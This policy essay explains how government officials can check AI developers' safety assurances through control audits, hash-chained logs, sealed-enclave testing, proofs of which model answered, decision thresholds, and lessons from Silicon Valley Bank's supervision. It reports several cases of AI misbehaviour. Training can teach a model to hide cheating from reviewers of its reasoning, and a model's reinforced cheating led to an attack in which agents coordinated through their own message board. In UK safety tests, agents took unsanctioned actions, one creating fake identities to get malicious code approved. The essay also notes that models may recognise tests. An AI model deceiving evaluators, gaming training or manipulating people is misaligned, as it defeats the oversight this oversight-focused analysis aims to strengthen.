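In theory the IAEA can demand a "special inspection" of a place that a state has not declared, but it has hardly ever done so, apart from two minor cases in 1992 and 1993. Kelley also argues that it has lost the right in practice, because using it now would cause a diplomatic crisis. A government with a right to enter an AI company should use it on a routine schedule from the first year, so that a visit does not look like an accusation.

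### What audits of company controls achieve

The United States has more than twenty years' experience of making companies' financial reporting checkable. An ordinary financial audit covers a listed company's accounts, and Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 adds checks on how the company produces them. Each year, managers must assess whether their internal controls work. These are routine checks that catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that whoever orders goods cannot also approve the payment. At larger companies, the outside auditor must then test the controls and give an opinion on the managers' assessment. Managers cannot call their controls effective if there is even one "material weakness", a flaw serious enough to let a significant error through.

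Smaller companies are exempt from the auditor's test, so researchers can compare companies that undergo it with those that don't. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) studied companies that had declared their controls effective. Those with only their managers' word for it later had to correct their published accounts at a rate 46 per cent higher than those with an auditor's opinion. If 5 in 100 audited companies had to make corrections, about 7 in 100 of the others would. That is a useful improvement, but most of the unaudited claims also held up. Part of the gap may reflect size, since small companies have fewer accountants.

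A more recent comparison, GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), examined a random sample of 100 companies that corrected their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 companies exempt from needing an auditor's opinion, 73 per cent admitted to ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 per cent of the 44 that needed one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. GAO also warns against generalising from the sample.

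The costs are clearer. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then levelled off. Small companies pay more relative to their size, and companies of every size also pay for the staff and software that run the controls. Such sums would be negligible for a frontier developer but could matter to a start-up, and a rule that drives out small developers leaves governments with fewer alternatives to the large ones.

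A control audit would suit many AI assurances. The auditor could check whether somebody outside the product team approved each release, whether monitoring alerts reached a person, and whether that person acted on them. Financial regulators can judge whether their audits work because false accounts often come to light later, and companies then have to correct them in public. But AI safety has no equivalent yet. A complete public register of incidents would come closest, and without one nobody will know whether control audits make developers any safer.

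Regulators can also make institutions harder to check. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's test of controls. About 81 per cent of listed companies would qualify, though they make up only about 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects in a letter to the commission that this turns a temporary concession for young companies into the permanent default. The proposal would also exempt newly listed companies for at least five years, instead of one. If the commission adopts it unchanged, Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, could go without an audit of its financial controls until late 2031, even though it is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

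### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

A company can make its records hard to alter with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, the fingerprint of each new entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. Suppose the company sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every evening, and a manager later deletes a warning from March. When an auditor recomputes the chain, every fingerprint from the deleted entry onward differs from the one the regulator holds. The regulator doesn't need to see the records, so the company can deposit the fingerprints without giving away secrets.

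This method is ready to use. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. Connecting it to every system that matters is harder, and it cannot reveal a warning that nobody wrote down. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more ambitious design. The company would commit to records of its computing work before learning which ones outsiders would check, and the outsiders would then test a random sample. Each record could tie one run of a model to a particular chip and time, which would link the log to the inventory. If the company left work out, the chips that did it would appear idle, and the company would have to explain why.

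### Testing a model in a sealed computer

Auditors and developers often need to keep secrets from each other. If an auditor sends test questions through the developer's ordinary service, the developer receives them in plain text and may train on them, even by accident. If the developer hands over the model's weights, it risks losing its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid both problems using a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the computer's own operator cannot look into.

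The enclave depends on hardware attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a distant computer is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that vouches for the chip's signature.
2. As the computer starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it.
3. The outsider sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
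4. The chip signs a report containing that number and the fingerprints.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software they trust, ideally by rebuilding it from public source code.

The two sides send in the weights and the questions only after that. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. Each side must also approve the other's code. If a company's code is secret, the company can hide parts of it, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Once both sides have agreed, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they chose in advance.

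In the summer of 2026, AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had ever processed, including some on cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, put the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, based on earlier work on the chip. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

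The pilot fell short of the design. Google could not rewrite the model to use only public code, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect the auditor unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test, so AVERI had to trust Google to some extent. A government could avoid Google's dual role by renting the enclave from another provider.

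The method works today for a small model that fits on one chip. The largest models need many chips, and the next step is to connect them securely. Even with a perfect version, a model could still recognise that it is being tested, although secret questions prevent the developer from training it on the test. People would also still have to decide who can read the result. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

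### Proving which model answered

An auditor may test one model while customers get another. A mathematical proof can show which model produced an answer, but until recently such proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and proposes a lighter method. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that is much faster.

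The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the answer came from a different model, the check fails. Anthropic tested its version of this system, FlashProve, on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The fingerprint took about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests, and each proof takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve can prove 1,000 tokens from this model in about nine seconds. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

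Proving that an answer came from the promised model still takes 72 to 94 times as much work from a graphics chip as running the model normally, but a provider would need to prove only a sample of its answers. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers, an official who demanded proofs for 300 answers, picked at random after the provider had sent them, would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the provider's computing.

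That plan will not work for ordinary services yet. FlashProve covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its top-scoring word, while commercial services normally use different arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the provable version, none matched it at every position. An honest provider would therefore have failed the check too. The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens, about a page or two of text, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it for Claude. The team has proved the protocol secure in the proof-checking language Lean, but does not promise that the software matches the protocol in every detail.

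If engineers solve these problems, the proofs would fit well with Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit findings expire automatically once their assumptions stop holding. An official who saw the fingerprint change would know at once that the audited model was no longer in use. However, the proof covers only the model, so it would still pass if a developer switched off a filter that screens the model's answers.

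### How a developer differs from a fragile regime

An official who relies on a developer has two of the problems the Americans had in Tehran and Kabul. Most of the information comes from people who benefit from good news, and insiders who contradict it may suffer for doing so. Most of the differences favour the official, but only under certain conditions.

Developers are subject to law. California can take OpenAI to court and demand its emails, whereas Washington could not fine the Shah for refusing to answer questions about his opponents. This power is of little use if the emails and logs don't exist, so the law also has to specify which records a company must keep and for how long. It is even less useful to a government on another continent, whose position towards an American or Chinese developer is close to Washington's towards the Shah.

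A government can also replace a developer more easily than it can replace an ally, provided it has prepared. A tax office that has built all its systems around one model cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers. An office could keep this threat credible by running part of its work on a second supplier's model for a week each year. Changing suppliers does not address internal deployment, because a developer that has lost a government contract can still run dangerous agents in its own research environment. Only a right of entry or a legal power to stop the work addresses that.

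The official is worse off with an AI developer in one respect, because a developer can abandon a safeguard without any outward sign. Everyone knew when the Shah fell, but the official may go on relying on an abandoned safeguard for months. Records and inspections therefore matter more for AI developers than they did for regimes whose failure was bound to become public.

Governments also need to reward openness. By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively, and the IAEA had documented thoroughly that the country no longer had any nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. A developer that opens its files and gets the same treatment as one that keeps them shut has little reason to open them again, so governments should reward a good audit with something of value, such as faster approval for public contracts.

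### Where good records fall short

Companies can stage their readiness by tidying the files before a visit, coaching staff and showing the auditor an exemplary team. Surprise visits and logs that nobody can rewrite make this harder, but AI developers can also mislead auditors in a subtler way, without any bad faith. In an argument by Apollo Research that MINT Research describes, a developer notices that a half-trained model's written reasoning mentions cheating, so it adds examples of cleaner reasoning and continues training. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to write clean reasoning without learning to stop cheating. An auditor who sees only the finished model will then read reassuring transcripts.

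Apollo's remedy is to let outsiders examine intermediate versions of the model and a record of every change the developer made during development. Apollo would gain business from this, but the Hugging Face attack supports its case. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible for the attack, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. The outside investigators could not look into this because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose.

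A second objection is that people attend to what they have to record and neglect the rest. The South African engineers kept no accounts of depleted uranium because they didn't think it mattered, not because they were hiding it. AI developers will make similar misjudgements, because nobody knows in advance what the next incident will look like. An incident report form written in early 2026 is unlikely to have had a box for agents that communicate through their own message board. The investigators could reconstruct the board used in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept the raw transcripts, of which they used about 1,300. Developers should therefore keep the raw material, and not only the forms they fill in from it, for as long as they can afford to.

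The most basic objection is that a company can be easy to check and still be unsafe. Anthropic has disclosed that its process for screening training environments "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it", and that it has not measured how well the process works. The admission is a good sign about Anthropic's openness, but an official who gave the company credit for it would be wrong to overlook the problems it suggests in the company's training.

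Audit-readiness changes an official's judgement mainly by making later evidence more informative. Suppose that good records and a full inventory let an audit catch 80 per cent of unsound developers instead of 30 per cent, and that the audit never flags a sound one. A clean result then raises an official's confidence that a developer is sound from 70 to 92 per cent, instead of to 77. This gain applies to questions that records can answer, such as whether the company ran a test or who approved a release, but better records may do little to reveal whether a model has hidden aims.

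## Deciding how far to rely on the assurance

An official usually has to decide before all the doubts about an assurance are gone, and can go wrong in two ways. Relying on a false assurance costs the government and the public an average amount H, and refusing a true one costs them D, mainly in benefits they go without. If p is the probability that the assurance is false, relying costs pH on average and refusing costs (1 − p)D. Relying is therefore cheaper when:

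p < D/(D + H)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains an equivalent rule that doctors use to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The official needs only the ratio of H to D, which is often easier to estimate than either amount.

### One model, two uses

In the running example, an official's confidence in a developer rose from 70 to 92 per cent after an assurance and a passed test. If an unsound developer's assurance is false, the probability p that this assurance is false is about 8 per cent.

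Suppose a health ministry is considering the model for two jobs, and wrongly refusing it would cost $20 million in either. In the first job, the model would summarise patients' records for doctors, and a false assurance would cost $100 million. H is five times D, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent, and the ministry can rely on the assurance. In the second, the model would run hospitals' computer networks, and a false assurance would cost $1 billion. H is fifty times D, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, and the ministry should not rely on the same assurance.

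If an audit catches 80 per cent of false assurances and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts p to about 1.7 per cent, just below the threshold for running the networks.

Whether to order the audit is a separate decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that a doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Outside that range, the result isn't worth the cost and risk of the test. The table applies this approach to an audit that costs $1 million.

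| | Summarising records | Running networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rely without an audit if p is below | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Order the audit if p is between | 1.3% and 48% | 0.1% and 8.6% |
| Refuse without an audit if p is above | 48% | 8.6% |

If p is 8 per cent, the audit is worth ordering for both jobs. The ministry could let the model summarise records without an audit, but ordering one would cut the average loss from $7.9 million to $2.6 million, including the fee. The audit is barely worthwhile for the networks, and if p were 10 per cent, the ministry should refuse that job straight away, because even a clean audit would leave p above 2 per cent.

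### Where the numbers mislead

The inputs are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the decision. After a clean result, p is 2.1 per cent if the audit catches 75 per cent of false assurances instead of 80, and 2.6 per cent if the official's initial confidence was 60 per cent instead of 70. In either case, the ministry should not let the model run the networks. An official should vary each guess within a plausible range, and look for a more limited form of reliance if the decision keeps changing.

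Errors that the test and the audit share are harder to spot. The calculation assumes that the audit catches false assurances equally well whether or not they passed the test. But a dangerous model may have passed because it recognised the test, and it may recognise the auditor's tests too. If the audit catches only 40 per cent of such cases, a clean result leaves p at about 5 per cent.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. Suppose one false assurance in ten leads to a disaster that costs $10 billion. The average cost of a false assurance, H, is then $1 billion. If an official also defines p as the chance of a disaster instead of the chance of a false assurance, p falls from 8 to 0.8 per cent, and the official underestimates the average loss by a factor of ten. Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that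 people may value the two kinds of harm differently. If the minister considers a dollar of harm from a faulty model twice as bad as a dollar of lost benefit, the threshold for the networks falls to 1 per cent, and the clean audit is no longer enough.

Irreversible harm is the most serious problem. A ministry that makes hundreds of small decisions can expect its losses and gains to average out, but it cannot average out a catastrophe. Refusal is usually reversible. If the ministry can refuse in March and accept in June, D is only the loss from three months' delay, which lowers the threshold. Treating irreversible harm as infinitely bad would go too far, because the threshold would be zero and the official could never rely on any assurance. It is more practical to set H high but finite, demand evidence from more than one kind of source, and prefer choices that can be reversed.

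### Options between yes and no

Limiting what the model is used for is the simplest compromise. With p at 8 per cent, an official can rely on the assurance for any job where H is less than about 12 times D. The ministry could therefore let the model summarise records now and decide about the networks later.

Halving the number of hospitals roughly halves both H and D, so limiting the scale leaves the threshold about the same. A small start still helps if it produces evidence before the ministry adds more hospitals, or if the harm grows faster than the number of hospitals. For instance, a hospital with a network failure can send patients to its neighbours, but not when a hundred hospitals fail together.

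Reliance should also have an end date, because an assurance can become false without anyone telling the official. Suppose the chance of this is one in 1,000 each month. After a clean audit, p would pass the 2 per cent threshold for the networks in about three months. For the summaries, p starts at 8 per cent and the ministry can accept 17, so p would take ten months to reach the threshold even if the monthly chance were one in 100.

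Some changes should end reliance before that date. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a new report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An official could use the same trigger and add changes in the developer's governance, such as a rewritten safety policy or the departure of the person who could stop a release. The contract should suspend reliance automatically until the official renews it, because a busy office that only has a right to reconsider will probably let the old decision stand.

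A fallback, such as a second supplier or a way to run the networks by hand, reduces the harm, H. If it prevents 80 per cent of the harm, H falls from $1 billion to $200 million and the threshold rises to 9 per cent, so the ministry could rely on the assurance without an audit. The fallback reduces the average loss by the same amount as the audit would, and it does not require the developer's cooperation or a way to detect hidden aims. It works only if somebody notices the failure in time and staff have practised switching to it.

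Penalties for false statements make the assurance better evidence. If a penalty made unsound developers give the assurance only 50 per cent of the time instead of 85, p after the passed test would be about 5 per cent instead of 8. SB 53's fines cover materially false statements about compliance, but they are too small to have that effect on a rich company. The European Commission has a stronger tool, the formal request for information, which must state that the developer can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first such requests in late August 2026, including one set on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Officials who have this power should put their most important questions in a formal request, even if the developer has already answered them in a blog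 post.

### When the developer refuses access

Financial auditors have detailed rules for managers who restrict an audit. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, requires the auditor to take these steps:

1. Ask the managers to remove the restriction.
2. If they refuse, tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence.
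3. If there is none, and any undetected errors could be significant but confined to part of the accounts, give a "qualified" opinion that the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of the gap.
4. If the errors could affect the accounts as a whole, withdraw. If that is impossible, "disclaim", which means giving no opinion.

An AI auditor could follow the same steps. If the auditor cannot see one team's incident log, they might qualify the report. If they cannot get a list of the company's models, they should give no opinion on the company.

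The standard also stops auditors from softening their opinions by using vague phrases such as "subject to" in a qualified opinion, or by approving one part of the accounts in a report that disclaims an opinion on the whole. An auditor who leaves an Irish company generally has to tell the national supervisor why within a month. METR's offer of a silent exit to four AI developers falls well short of that. A government that pays for an audit should insist on something closer to the Irish rule.

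Auditors give an "adverse" opinion, rather than disclaiming one, only when they have enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong. Refusal alone does not prove anything false. However, IAASA notes that a restriction imposed by managers may affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud, and an official can reason the same way.

How much a refusal should raise p, the probability that the developer is unsound, depends on how often a sound developer would refuse. If p starts at 8 per cent, and 10 per cent of sound developers and 50 per cent of unsound ones would refuse, a refusal raises p to 30 per cent. If there is an innocent reason to refuse, so that those shares are 40 and 60 per cent, p rises only to 12 per cent.

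Security can be such a reason. By May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models. Journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access from becoming a security risk, and its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A careful developer could reasonably hesitate to grant access without those details.

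The official can test whether security is the real reason for a refusal by offering a safer route, such as letting two cleared inspectors read the records at the company's offices. If the developer still refuses, the official can fairly draw an adverse inference, provided the request was specific, the company could have met it, and the official had explained what a refusal would imply. The inference is stronger if rivals agreed to the same request or the developer had promised the material. For example, the Midas Project, a watchdog, says OpenAI has not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the watchdog is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that publication was always too risky. Even then, the inference should apply mainly to the subject of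 the missing documents, because a refusal to discuss loss of control is little evidence about how well the company protects customers' data.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Officials can have enough evidence and still fail to act on it, as those at the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank served mainly technology and life-science companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it had put much of the money into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

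The Federal Reserve found in its own review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. A finding is a formal notice that a bank has to fix something.

| Period | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Weak management of interest-rate risk, in three successive examinations | Gave written or spoken advice; no formal finding until November 2022 |
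| November 2021 | Six problems with how the bank managed its supply of cash | Issued findings, but left a four-month-old satisfactory rating in place |
| May 2022 | An ineffective risk-management programme, and weaknesses in the board and internal audit | Issued findings; lowered the rating for governance in August |
| From July 2022 | Repeated failures of the bank's own cash stress tests, in breach of a regulation | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
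| Second half of 2022 to March 2023 | Falling deposits and mounting losses on securities | Spent more than seven months on an enforcement agreement; the bank failed before receiving it |

The bank also made its risks look smaller by changing the assumptions it used to measure them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors deliberated too much and kept gathering evidence in search of consensus. The new supervisory team took as its default the good rating the bank had earned as a smaller firm, which made a downgrade harder. If that rating had expired when the bank outgrew its old category, the team would have had to justify a good rating rather than a bad one.

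Supervisors who wait for near-certainty before acting set their threshold too high. A supervisor who acts only when 95 per cent sure that a bank is unsound is assuming that wrongly trusting the bank would do one-nineteenth as much harm as wrongly disciplining it. Few people would defend that ratio for a bank with more than $200 billion in assets.

Reviewers disagree about why the staff waited. In interviews for the 2023 review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof. According to the Federal Reserve, they had dropped a planned enforcement agreement about information technology in 2021 because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. In a newer review, Starling Advisory Group attributes the delays to a "culture of risk aversion" and confusion over who could decide, and says the 2018 changes in banking rules did not cause them. NBC Palm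 Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the Starling review for appearing to "rewrite history", and had earlier questioned Starling's connections to the official in charge of supervision when the rules were loosened.

Both explanations could be partly right, and the two reviews agree that supervisors acted too slowly. Neither review is ideal evidence, because Federal Reserve staff wrote the 2023 one in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) admits, and the Federal Reserve did not release Starling's full report when it announced the findings in September 2026. In November 2021, supervisors identified gaps in the bank's plan for raising emergency cash. The bank had fixed them only partly when it failed, according to the Federal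 Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In 2022, it did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Tougher supervision might not have saved the bank, but an enforcement agreement delivered in 2022 would at least have given its managers a stronger reason to fix the plan.

An official who relies on an AI developer can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what action each kind of finding will lead to, who can order it and by when. For example, if a developer has not repaired a monitoring system within 30 days, a named official would suspend the use of the developer's AI in hospitals without anyone else's agreement. The Federal Reserve has since introduced monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors.

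The official should also record the open problems whenever the government accepts an assurance. At a June 2026 trial, Silicon Valley Bank's former finance chief defended the bank's appetite for risk by testifying that regulators had consistently given it satisfactory ratings (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*). An AI developer could likewise cite an unconditional government approval to defend the risks it took.

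### The case against demanding too much

Checking delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. If a model can find security flaws in hospital software, every month of delay leaves those flaws open to criminals. Audits are also sometimes wrong. In the ministry's decision about the networks, an audit that wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound developers saves only about $0.9 million before the fee, so it is no longer worth $1 million.

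Fixed costs favour large companies. A $1 million audit would barely affect a frontier developer, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue 10 per cent of that revenue. SB 53 deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a size threshold can delay scrutiny of a fast-growing company, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. Policymakers had raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and supervisors were reluctant to prepare the bank for the stricter rules before it reached the new threshold. The Federal Reserve estimates that the change delayed tougher supervision by at least three years. An AI developer could grow even faster, so governments should also consider what its models can do. They could subsidise audits for small companies whose models are dangerous enough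 to need them.

Access creates risks, because each additional person who can read a company's security plans or copy its model is another target for thieves. Tests can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour.

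These reasons justify asking for less when the stakes are low or the answer could not change the decision. Once a check has produced a serious finding, the government already has the evidence, so the same reasons do not justify a slow response. For high-stakes uses, an official can reduce the burden of checking by asking a few precise questions, accepting another government's audit if it covers the same model and use, and reading sensitive records without taking copies.

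### The procedure on one page

1. **Claim.** Write down exactly what the developer says, with the date, models and uses it covers. Split it into parts that evidence could show to be false.
2. **Developer's word.** Mark every part that rests on it. Ask how likely an unsound developer would be to say the same.
3. **Outside evidence.** Test the released model as an ordinary customer with secret questions. Check incidents, staff accounts, filings and computing power.
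4. **Stakes.** For each use, estimate H, D and p, and compare p with D/(D + H). Vary the guesses, and look for weaknesses that several pieces of evidence share.
5. **Audit.** Order one if the result could change the decision. Choose and pay the auditor independently of the developer, and secure the right to read the full report.
6. **Inspection.** Check that the developer's lists are complete before sampling from them. Use surprise visits for anything staff could change overnight.
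7. **Governing arrangement.** Find out who can cancel the promise, what it would cost them and how much notice the government would get.
8. **Refused access.** Ask again, offer a safer route and look for other evidence. If the gap remains, exclude the affected uses and consider raising p.
9. **Decision.** Rely, rely within limits or refuse. Record the reasons, the open problems and the estimate of p, so that somebody can later check the judgement.
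10. **Expiry.** Set an end date, and list the changes in the model or the company that suspend reliance at once.
11. **Fallback.** Prepare it before relying on the model, and practise using it.
12. **Follow-up.** Give every open finding a deadline, a consequence and a named person with the power to impose it.
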